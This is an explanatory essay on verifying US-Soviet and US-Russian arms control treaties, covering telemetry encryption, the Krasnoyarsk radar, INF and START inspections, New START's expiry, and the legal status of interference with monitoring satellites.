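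Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defense minister, said in 1979 that his country would not encrypt information essential to verifying the treaty. But Humphrey cited reports that the Soviets had encrypted over 70 percent of the telemetry from a Typhoon test in January 1980. The American press later reported that some tests of another missile, the SS-X-25, were entirely encrypted. The United States suspected that the SS-X-25 was a second new type of ICBM, when the treaty allowed only one. Moscow described it as a modernized SS-13. To tell which it was, analysts needed a good estimate of the missile's throw-weight, which telemetry would have helped them make. In January 1984 President Reagan included the encryption in a list of Soviet violations he sent to Congress.

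When the Americans complained in the SCC, the Soviets reportedly asked which data the Americans needed and which of those were encrypted. The question was fair because the rule depended on what data were needed, but the United States could not answer it without revealing what its antennas could collect.

Graybeal had warned about this "slippery slope" in 1979, but he preferred the vague wording because it left the United States freer to challenge Soviet behavior. The wording made challenges possible but gave neither side a way to settle them. SIPRI thought the best solution was a complete ban on encryption, so that the two sides wouldn't have to argue over each channel. The two governments adopted a near-complete ban in the 1991 START treaty.

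SIPRI doubted that the encryption was meant to hide a secret program. The United States could tell at once that a signal was encrypted, so using encryption to hide a violation would have drawn attention to it. Whatever the motive, the encryption denied the United States evidence about one of the treaty's most disputed limits.

### The lost stations in Iran

The United States lost another source of test data in early 1979, when the Iranian revolution closed American monitoring stations in northern Iran. According to Milburn and Watman's paper *SALT II*, radars in Iran and Turkey tracked missiles launched from the Soviet test centers at Tyuratam and Kapustin Yar. The radar and radio signals involved travel in nearly straight lines, so a distant station cannot follow a missile until the missile climbs above the horizon, when part of the engines' burn is already over. The Iranian stations were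 close enough to observe an earlier part of the flight.

Milburn and Watman argued that critics were confusing the needs of military planners, who want to know everything about a new missile, with those of treaty monitors, who need to know only the characteristics the treaty limits. The United States could still detect launches with infrared satellites and with over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere. Ships near the impact area could observe the warheads, and Rhyolite satellites could intercept telemetry.

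That answer was convincing for the number of launchers, which photographic satellites counted, and for the number of warheads released in a test. It was less convincing for small changes in throw-weight or launch weight, for which data from the first minutes of flight were valuable. Humphrey pointed out that American intelligence had more to monitor under SALT II than under SALT I, just as it was losing sources. He noted that the stations in Turkey were also at risk, and that Soviet spies had compromised the Rhyolite satellite and the KH-11 photographic satellite.

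Officials distinguished between the two needs. In April 1979 Harold Brown, the defense secretary, estimated that restoring enough coverage to verify SALT II would take about a year. According to press reports that month, Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, said full replacement would take until 1984. The United States later opened stations in western China with the Chinese government's help. New antennas could recover the signals but could not decode the encrypted ones.

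### Krasnoyarsk, and the American radars

The most serious violation of the ABM Treaty was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. An American satellite photographed it under construction on a routine pass in 1983. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), its transmitter building was almost 500 feet long and 300 feet wide. The radar faced Alaska and closely resembled a missile-tracking radar at Pechora, in the northwest of the Soviet Union.

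Large early-warning radars can also guide missile defenses, and they take years to build. The treaty therefore required any new ones to be built on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, which would make them less useful for defending the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory.

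The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States replied that its design and direction made little sense for that purpose, and Reagan put it on his 1984 list. The argument continued until October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's legislature that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then tore it down.

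The Heritage Foundation saw the radar as part of a plan to break out of the treaty with a nationwide defense, but it also noted that the radar closed a gap in Soviet coverage of missiles approaching from the northeast. Later Soviet accounts support the simpler explanation that the military wanted warning from that direction and a legal site in the far north would have been much more expensive. The Soviet government seems to have broken the treaty for convenience and then defended the decision for six years.

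Moscow also complained about American radars. In 1975 it suggested that one on Shemya Island, Alaska, was an illegal ABM radar. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the United States used it for early warning, tracking objects in space and as one of its national technical means. In October 1978 the Soviets asked about PAVE PAWS, two large new radars in Massachusetts and California, which they feared could serve a nationwide defense. The Americans answered that these radars gave early warning of missiles launched from submarines and replaced obsolete equipment. Both stood near the coasts and faced outward, as the treaty required.

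The Soviets had a better case against the American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. In the 1980s the United States began replacing the old equipment at both stations with modern phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States argued that the rule applied only to future deployments and that both stations had existed before 1972, but it was debatable whether a new radar at an old station counted as a future deployment. In 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at Thule and Fylingdales, but the United States refused and completed both radars.

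### What the observers missed

In all these disputes one side had detected something. Known failures of detection are fewer, but there were some. In 1975 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would report being six submarine launchers over the threshold of 740. They reported being 23 over. Analysts checked again and concluded that the Soviets were right, so the United States had learned of its error from the country it was monitoring. McCrory said the agency had warned that one more submarine might have left for sea trials, which would account for much of the difference. The Soviets were not in violation, because they had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers.

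Monitoring partly failed at Krasnoyarsk. The United States discovered the radar years before it could have worked, but by then the Soviets had put up a building almost the length of two football fields. Analysts could also see a violation where there was none. In 1975 bright flashes made it look as if the Soviets had tried to blind American satellites, but the government concluded that the flashes came from large fires along broken gas pipelines.

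These cases came to light because somebody eventually learned the truth, but successful cheating would leave no such record. In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard quotes the American reconnaissance expert Amrom Katz as saying, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Katz was joking, since nobody can find what has been successfully hidden. If a country commits ten violations and its rival detects three, the rival's files contain only those three and show a detection rate of 100 percent, the same rate they would show if it had detected all ten.

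To learn the real rate, the rival would need a second, independent source, such as defectors, opened archives or inspections. No secret force of Soviet ICBMs has since come to light. But the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons program in violation of a 1972 convention, and the West learned its true scale only after scientists began to defect in 1989. Laboratory work is far easier to hide from a satellite than a missile field is. The case for trusting the launcher counts therefore depends on how visible launchers were, and the lack of detected violations adds little.

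### Was detection enough?

Critics of SALT thought that detection was often useless. Humphrey accepted that American satellites and antennas collected good evidence, but argued that slow analysis and weak enforcement wasted it. Analysts had taken from early 1973 to early 1975 to describe the SS-19 confidently, even before the Soviets encrypted telemetry on a large scale and the United States lost its monitoring stations in Iran. Five new Soviet missiles were on the way. He wrote that three questions had taken seven years, three years and two and a half years to resolve, and that the United States had given in on every significant question. He also cited charges that Henry Kissinger had, in six cases, kept important intelligence from other officials for more than two months.

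SALT II allowed the size of existing ICBMs to change by only five percent. In his best-known technical argument, Humphrey asked how anyone could verify that limit when the United States reportedly knew the volume of existing Soviet missiles only to within about ten percent.

The objection is serious, but the two figures are not directly comparable. SALT II applied its 5 percent limits to a missile's length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight, not to its volume. A missile that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has almost 16 percent more volume (1.05³ ≈ 1.16). Analysts may also measure a change more accurately than a total. A bathroom scale that always reads 10 percent too high will still show that somebody has gained 5 percent. This helps only if the error stays the same from one measurement to the next, and encryption made that less likely by removing some of the data. Humphrey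 had good reason to say that the United States would have trouble proving a small violation.

Defenders of SALT replied that a small violation would not matter much. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) claimed that American means were ample to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage. Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapon took at least ten years to get from research to deployment, and a cheater would have to hide nearly every stage. Graybeal added that a cheater always risked getting caught, and that a secret program would probably be slower and more expensive, with less reliable weapons because engineers could not test them properly.

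SIPRI tested this argument on an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 MIRVed ICBMs, each 25 to 30 meters long, in ordinary-looking factory buildings. The Soviets would have to assemble the missiles in widely scattered sheds, bring in warheads and crews, and connect everything to a command system, risking exposure at each step. Even then, they would be gambling that the United States would not retaliate with its surviving weapons. SIPRI found no evidence that any government would take such risks. It proposed, as a working rule, that the more a violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to hide.

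The defenders had the better argument about secret missile forces. But their rule doesn't cover the SS-19, which mattered a great deal militarily. The Soviets hardly had to hide it, because the text allowed it. The rule also doesn't help with a government that carries on after being caught, as the Soviets did at Krasnoyarsk. Some critics thought Moscow deliberately chose violations ambiguous enough that an American president who wanted to preserve the treaty could excuse them.

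### From "adequate" to "effective"

Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials asked whether verification was "adequate", which Milburn and Watman defined as a high enough chance of timely discovery to deter a significant violation. This standard did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the Soviets did something suspicious, the United States could question them, and an evasive answer would itself be informative.

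The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, asked for "effective" rather than "adequate" verification. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, explained in 1988 that this meant the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The change was small on paper, since Carter's officials had said nearly the same about "adequate" verification.

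The new administration was much less willing to excuse ambiguous behavior or treat small violations as unimportant. It published lists of Soviet violations, where earlier administrations had preferred to settle questions in private. It also made less use of the SCC, the one place where the Soviets had quietly changed their behavior. Everard describes the SCC as heavily downplayed from 1981 to 1985, which SIPRI attributes partly to the administration's reluctance to recognize a body associated with SALT.

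The stricter standard also led American negotiators to ask the Soviets to hand over data and admit inspectors under the treaties that followed.

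## What could satellites not see, and what was added?

Missile silos stayed in place, but by the 1980s the Soviet Union was also putting nuclear missiles on trucks, including the medium-range SS-20 and the SS-25, an ICBM. An analyst who found nine of these missiles in one forest on Monday and nine in another on Thursday could not tell whether the Soviets had nine or eighteen.

Satellites could not see spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads under a nose cone. Later treaties added measures to cover what satellites missed. They confined mobile missiles to listed places and gave them identification numbers, stationed inspectors at factory gates to count missiles before anyone could store them, and let inspectors look under nose cones.

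These measures made the treaties much longer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification*, the 1972 agreements covered missile defenses in six typewritten pages and offensive weapons in one and a half. The treaty that President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed in December 1987 was about 200 pages long.

### A ban on a whole class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet. A complete ban is in one respect easier to check than a ceiling, because finding a single missile after the deadline proves a violation without a full count. But this ban also covered missiles in storage, which could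 be hidden from satellites.

Under the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers as of November 1, 1987, and updated it when the treaty entered into force and every six months after that. Until they were destroyed, the missiles had to stay at listed sites except in transit, which could take no more than 25 days. The owner had to report each move within 48 hours of its end, including where the missile had been at least once every four days during the move. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 outside the listed sites and not in transit would therefore have been evidence of a violation. The treaty also counted every SS-20 launch canister, the sealed tube that holds the missile, as a complete missile unless its owner proved that it was empty.

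Inspectors then checked the lists. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), a history of the American inspection agency, reports that ten-person teams could visit 130 Soviet and 31 American sites within the first 60 days of inspections. Other teams watched crews destroy the missiles and launchers. For example, a crew had to cut the chassis of an American Pershing II launcher into two roughly equal pieces, away from any joint, so that nobody could bolt it back together.

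Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the host had to get the team to the site within nine hours, and the visit could last no more than 24 hours. Both countries used their full quota of 60 in the first three years. Inspectors could visit only sites that were on the lists or had once been on them, so only satellites and other intelligence could check a warehouse that Moscow had never declared.

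### Two missiles in similar canisters

The hardest problem was telling the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it permitted because the missile's range of 10,500 kilometers was well above the treaty's limit. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and the Soviets planned to move SS-25s into some of the old SS-20 bases. The Americans feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

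At the bases, the two sides used radiation measurements to tell an SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, from an SS-25, which carried one. Warheads emit neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so inspectors could take a reading without opening the canister. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to get benchmark readings. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark for a permitted missile. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister.

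An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have given a reading on the test close to that of an SS-25, so the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were. If one of ten canisters held a disguised SS-20, they would have had a one in ten chance of picking it.

The inspectors used different checks at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals where a factory had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s. Neutron readings would have been little use there, presumably because the missiles left the factory without warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans watched the gates around the clock and patrolled the perimeter, but they could not enter the factory. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 and take an image of its contents.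 The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also look inside a canister of their choice.

The Arms Control Wonk (2009) blog explains that the two sides watched production because mobile missiles are designed to be hard to find. To build a secret force of SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have needed a plant other than Votkinsk, which US inspectors watched. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Both sides ended this monitoring on May 31, 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department.

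Inspectors were not always able to use their right to look. On March 1, 1990, the American commander at Votkinsk asked to X-ray a railcar with a new scanner called CargoScan. The Soviets had not accepted that the scanner was ready, and they raised questions about X-ray safety and the storage of its tapes. The railcar sat under American observation until March 9, when the Soviets announced that it was leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans had the canister opened and looked inside. One of those present wrote in The Moscow Times (2015) that they shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. Two more railcars left the same day without a scan.

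Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the factory agreeing on changes. The scanner was working by the end of March, about 20 months after the first inspectors arrived. Until then, they had relied on scales, tape measures and opened canisters. The dispute also showed an advantage of having inspectors on site, since the Soviets could not send out an unscanned missile without the Americans knowing at once, and the Americans had a second way to check it.

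Some SS-25 bases had never housed SS-20s, so inspectors had no right to visit them, and the United States checked them by satellite instead. Six times a year, it could name a base. Within six hours of the request, the Soviets had to open the roofs of the base's missile garages and move the missiles on their launchers into the open, then leave them there until twelve hours after the request. This was a cooperative measure, something a state does on its own territory to make itself easier to check from outside.

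The INF Treaty kept the ban on interfering with national technical means. It also dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment, so an accuser no longer had to show why the other side had hidden something. An exception allowed the usual covers and weather shelters at missile deployment areas.

### Numbers on missiles and tapes of test flights

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, applied many of these methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 1,100 of those warheads on mobile ICBMs. Unlike the INF Treaty, it let each side keep many of its weapons, so the two sides again had to count them.

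According to Equipo Nizkor's *START I*, truck-mounted missiles had to be based in areas of at most five square kilometers, each with no more than ten launchers. An area could have only as many garages as its declared launchers needed. The missiles could leave for exercises and routine movements. After an exercise, inspectors could check that the launchers at the base and those still away did not exceed the declared number.

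Every ICBM for mobile launchers also had its own identification number. Suppose a government declared nine missiles at a base, and inspectors found nine. By comparing each missile's number with the declared list, the inspectors could check whether one of them was an undeclared missile standing in for a declared one that was somewhere else. To hide an extra missile, the government would have to keep it away from inspectors or give it a duplicate number, and inspectors might find the same number in two places.

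START I also expanded the use of displays for satellites. Seven times a year, each side could ask the other to show a group of mobile missiles, or all the movable heavy bombers at one air base. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after the request.

The treaty largely settled the argument over telemetry. In each missile test, the tester had to broadcast all its onboard measurements. With limited exceptions, it could not encrypt them, jam them, send them on a narrow beam or hide them in a capsule. It also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast, within 65 days under the version of the rules in the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002). The other side could compare these tapes with its own recordings.

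A tape is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its numbers mean, so the tester had to explain the measurements, but only those that showed the missile's acceleration, the separation of its stages and the release of its warheads. The treaty listed the necessary data for both sides, so neither had to ask for particular measurements and thereby reveal what it could intercept, which had been the difficulty under SALT II.

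Acceleration data helped to check limits on throw-weight because a missile's acceleration depends on its weight. For illustration, if an upper stage with 600,000 newtons of thrust weighs 20 metric tons with its load, its engine accelerates it at 30 meters per second squared (600,000 ÷ 20,000). Adding 200 kilograms lowers the acceleration to about 29.7. The protocol required data accurate to better than 0.1 meters per second squared, so an analyst who knew the thrust could detect the difference.

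Each side could still withhold some data on up to eleven test flights a year. The exceptions mostly covered old types of missile and measurements from the reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. Hot gas around the vehicle can block radio signals, so engineers sometimes have to record the data and recover it later. Neither side could ever encrypt data about how the missile's stages worked or how the bus released its warheads.

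### From assigned warheads to real ones

Like SALT II, START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, but it also let inspectors open a missile to confirm that it carried no more than that number. Either side could lower the number for some types. If the United States did this for its Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one. A promise not to fill every place on the platform, like the one the Americans had made in 1979, was no longer enough.

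The New START treaty of 2010 went further and counted the warheads each missile actually carried. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Before an inspection, the host told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host removed its nose cone so they could count. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

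A covered object might be a decoy or other equipment. The treaty let inspectors use neutron detectors to check objects that the host had declared non-nuclear, according to Sandia National Laboratories, which built new detectors for the purpose. This was simpler than the task at the SS-25 bases, since inspectors only had to confirm that there was no radiation from a nuclear warhead.

New START kept a rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, though it could carry many more. Air forces don't normally keep nuclear weapons on bombers in peacetime, so counting the warheads on board would usually have given zero.

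These visits are still necessary, even with better cameras. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, show a commercial satellite picture of a submarine with its missile hatches open. Even at a resolution of 30 centimeters, they could not tell whether the five bumps inside the tubes were missile canisters or watertight seals. They propose that governments expose the warheads on chosen missiles while a satellite passes overhead. This would set an upper limit on the number of warheads but could not show which were real.

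### One base, three checks

The declarations, satellites and inspectors were most useful together. Suppose a Soviet base under START I had 27 declared SS-25 launchers, nine in each of three areas, and the country had 300 such launchers in all.

The declaration states how many launchers and missiles the base has, where they are, and which identification number each missile carries. A dishonest government could put anything in it, but it is still useful because it gives the Americans specific claims to disprove.

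The Americans ask for a display of the whole base, which is allowed because one request can cover up to a tenth of the country's launchers, in this case 30. The Soviets open the roofs, and a satellite photographs 27 launchers. The Soviets could have driven an extra one away during the 12 hours of warning, so the analysts also compare earlier pictures, taken without notice. Those might show a 28th launcher standing outside, since it would have had no garage of its own.

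After the display ends, inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the identification numbers with the list. On another visit, they choose one missile and count its warheads. These inspections show much more about the missiles than satellite images could, but nothing about sites the inspectors cannot enter.

| What the Soviets might hide | What a satellite could detect | What inspectors could detect |
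|---|---|---|
| Three extra launchers at the base | The launchers, if they are outdoors when it passes | The launchers, if they are still there |
| Three spare missiles in an undeclared warehouse | Unusual trucks, fences or buildings, but not the missiles indoors | Nothing, if they cannot enter the warehouse |
| A second warhead on nine of the 27 missiles | Nothing | The extra warhead, if they choose one of the nine |

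In the last case, a single inspection has a one in three chance of finding a violation. Five inspections, each of a randomly chosen missile, would all miss it about 13 percent of the time, or (2/3)⁵. If only one missile had a second warhead, five inspections would miss it about 83 percent of the time. Inspectors, like satellites, are much more likely to find a large violation than a small one.

The spare missiles in the warehouse are the hardest case, but the Soviets would have had to get them past the inspectors at the factory gate or build them at a secret plant. START I let the Americans inspect certain places for secret assembly of mobile missiles. The crews would also have needed launchers and training, and a satellite might have photographed a launcher outside the permitted areas. None of these checks was certain to expose the missiles, but the Soviets would have had to evade every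 check for years.

Morić and Korda note that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is a better sign of one. A refusal is informative only if the treaty gave the other side a right to look. Under a potentially important exception in START I, either side could disperse its forces in a crisis and suspend inspections and displays until the dispersal ended, but it still had to keep its promise not to interfere with satellites.

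### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

The United States had proposed on-site inspections for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty, according to Harahan. Moscow had accepted them only in rare cases. A 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, for instance, provided for observers at some of the largest blasts, but it did not enter into force until 1990.

One explanation for the change is that satellites had made inspections easier to accept. By 1987 the Americans had been photographing Soviet missile bases for more than 25 years, so a visit to a known base revealed less than it would have in 1960. Satellites could also watch the rest of the country, so inspectors could confine themselves to listed sites. In addition, the two governments had spent 15 years discussing each other's compliance in private.

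Moscow had tolerated satellites since 1963, but this did not quickly lead it to accept inspections. In 1970 it refused even to discuss them, and in 1979 it signed SALT II, which provided for none. Satellites may even have delayed inspections, because they let the Americans sign treaties that did not require them. Mobile missiles explain why the Americans later asked for inspections again, but not why the Soviets agreed.

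The Soviet position on foreign inspectors changed soon after Gorbachev took power in 1985, starting with an agreement about troops, where the history of counting missile silos had little relevance. In September 1986 the Soviet Union joined the United States and 33 other countries, mostly European, in signing the Stockholm Document, which let small teams of officers inspect large military exercises. A country could not refuse an inspection. Only five took place in 1987, but Moscow had accepted foreign inspectors on its territory.

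Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that accepting inspections was one of many Soviet concessions. In February 1987 Moscow stopped insisting that an INF treaty be part of a larger deal on long-range weapons and missile defense. It later agreed to destroy its new SS-23 missiles and proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by a quarter. Gorbachev also wanted a treaty halving strategic weapons before Reagan left office, which gave him good reason to give way on inspections.

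The change in Soviet politics therefore explains better than satellites do why inspections became possible in the mid-1980s. Satellites more clearly influenced the details of the treaties, such as the displays and the rules limiting most visits to declared sites.

Later events fit the same explanation. Russia suspended New START in 2023, during its war with Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). President Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans kept "trying to get to our nuclear facilities". Inspectors had lost their access, but satellites kept flying, and in January 2025, while the treaty was suspended, the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations,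 particularly in the number of missiles and bombers. It is weaker evidence about warheads, which Russia could have added to existing missiles without any visible construction.

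## Is interfering with another state's monitoring satellites still forbidden?

The United States and Russia are still forbidden to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, but only because of a little-noticed 1974 treaty, which protects less than New START did. China has never had a binding obligation of this kind.

### What is left of the treaties

Most of the major arms treaties between Washington and Moscow after 1972 repeated the promise not to interfere. Krepon listed them in 2010, and the table gives their status in late 2026.

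| Agreement | Status |
|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ended in 2002, after the US withdrew |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Expired in 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | In force since 1990 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Never in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ended in 2019, after the US withdrew |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Russia left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it |
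| START I, 1991 | Expired in 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Never in force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Expired on February 5, 2026 |

Both governments confirmed the end of New START. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*, DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the treaty and its central limits had expired. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) said it assumed that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" in the context of the treaty, though it added that Russia intended to act responsibly.

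In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the treaty's ceilings for at least another year, but according to the ministry the United States never formally replied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a press report that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally, without either president's agreement. In mid-February 2026, after the treaty had expired, the American official Christopher Yeaw was asked about a "gentlemen's agreement" and answered, "I know of no such agreement," according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026). These proposals all concerned the number of weapons, so adopting them would not by itself have renewed the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites.

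In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and its Article II contains the same promise not to interfere as New START. Many commentators nevertheless assumed that the ban on interference would end with New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* said it would expire with that treaty. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), in a paper for The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, overlooked the test ban treaty when they called New START's clause the only legally binding one between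 the two countries.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty renews itself every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before a term ends. Neither government has announced giving notice, and the U.S. Department of State (2025) still covered the treaty in its April 2025 report on other countries' compliance. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, so its current term should run until December 2030. The 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for civil engineering has a similar clause, and neither side may end it while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is in force.

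The surviving clause protects only equipment used to check the limit on tests. A satellite that photographs the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya has a good claim to protection, and the same camera can photograph missile bases on its next pass. A satellite that detects missile launches or records telemetry has a weaker claim, because neither activity reveals much about an underground explosion. A separate 1971 agreement requires each side to tell the other at once about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, but does not ban the interference.

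Russia last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so for decades the two governments had little reason to argue over the 150-kiloton limit, but that may be changing. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten 2026) describes satellite pictures from 2023 that showed new tunnels and roads at the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing, though his energy secretary said this would not include explosions. Putin then told his military to prepare options for resuming tests. Each side now has a better reason to watch the other's test site, and the clause protects that monitoring.

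The ban on concealment, by contrast, ended with New START in February 2026, because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty does not contain one. Russia and the United States are now free to put roofs over their silos or encrypt all their telemetry. Gleason and Riesbeck expected more deception at Russian missile test ranges after New START. The end of inspections has also left the United States more dependent on satellites that must watch China, North Korea and Iran as well.

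### China and the test ban

The bilateral treaties covered only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later some of the Soviet Union's successor states. The CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons, extended the promise not to interfere to the other members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, including Britain and France. China, India, Israel and Japan were not parties to any of these treaties.

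China came closest to promising not to interfere in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Article IV forbids interference with national technical means that operate lawfully, though it lets states protect sensitive places unrelated to the treaty. China was wary of such monitoring even then, and declared on signing that it opposed using espionage in the name of verification to infringe on its sovereignty.

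The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the nine include China and the United States, which have only signed it, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty.

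Rusten points out that countries which have signed the treaty still have a legal duty not to act against its object and purpose. An American lawyer could argue that a Chinese laser aimed at a satellite watching China's test site would violate this duty, because a test ban that nobody can check is worth little. The argument is plausible for that site but hard to extend to satellites that photograph Chinese missile silos. The duty also does not put each of the treaty's articles into effect.

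In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, the technique of weakening the seismic signal that had troubled the test ban talks in the late 1950s. China called the charge an outright lie. The organization that runs the test ban's monitoring network said it had recorded two seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, roughly the smallest the network can identify as a possible nuclear test, so their cause was unclear. The test ban treaty provides for inspections to settle such cases, but they can't take place because the treaty is not in force.

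China and Russia have proposed a different commitment, a draft treaty that would ban weapons in space and the use of force against objects there. It would protect monitoring satellites along with all others, but it does not bind any state, and the United States has opposed it for years.

### Has the promise become customary law?

Customary international law binds states even without a treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If non-interference has become such a rule, Russia remained bound by it after New START ended, and China is probably bound too.

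The main evidence for a customary rule is that states have long left each other's satellites alone. Spy satellites have flown since 1960, and no country is publicly known to have destroyed another's. Gleason and Riesbeck write that the United States and Russia effectively extended the ban to all of each other's military and intelligence satellites, well beyond what the treaties required. More than 180 countries have also signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, whose text treats national technical means as legitimate.

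But leaving satellites alone does not prove that a government feels legally obliged to do so. It may fear for its own satellites, and most governments have never been able to attack one. The repeated clauses are also weak evidence of a general rule, because each protects only the checking of its own treaty. If negotiators had believed such a rule existed, they would have had less need to repeat the promise in each treaty. Gleason and Riesbeck conclude that without New START no international rule would explicitly forbid interference. They are wrong about the treaties, but their conclusion shows that even specialists who valued the ban did not assume it had become customary law.

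Even if there is no customary rule, general space law offers some protection. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space, and many scholars think deliberate interference with a satellite would violate that duty. The article also requires countries to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. A government planning to blind a satellite would be unlikely to warn the owner, so it would probably break this rule too. But the Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss what had happened.

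Destroying another country's satellite in peacetime would almost certainly violate the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, whatever the satellite was for. Milder interference, such as dazzling a camera for a few minutes or jamming a radar satellite over one region, is legally uncertain. The argument that customary international law forbids such acts is weak, because governments have neither consistently avoided them nor clearly treated them as illegal.

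### What states do in orbit

Since 2007 China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile. The Russian test, in November 2021, created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

New START was in force at the time, so Russia had broken it if Koplow was right that debris from such a test violates any treaty with a non-interference clause. The United States condemned the test as reckless, but the State Department certified that Russia had complied with New START in 2021. The American government evidently did not read the clause as Koplow did.

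In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth's surface or the air. That December, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on others to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. More than 30 countries have since made the pledge. The pledge is voluntary and does not cover lasers, jammers or attacks by other spacecraft. Countries that make it can still keep their missiles and test them without hitting anything.

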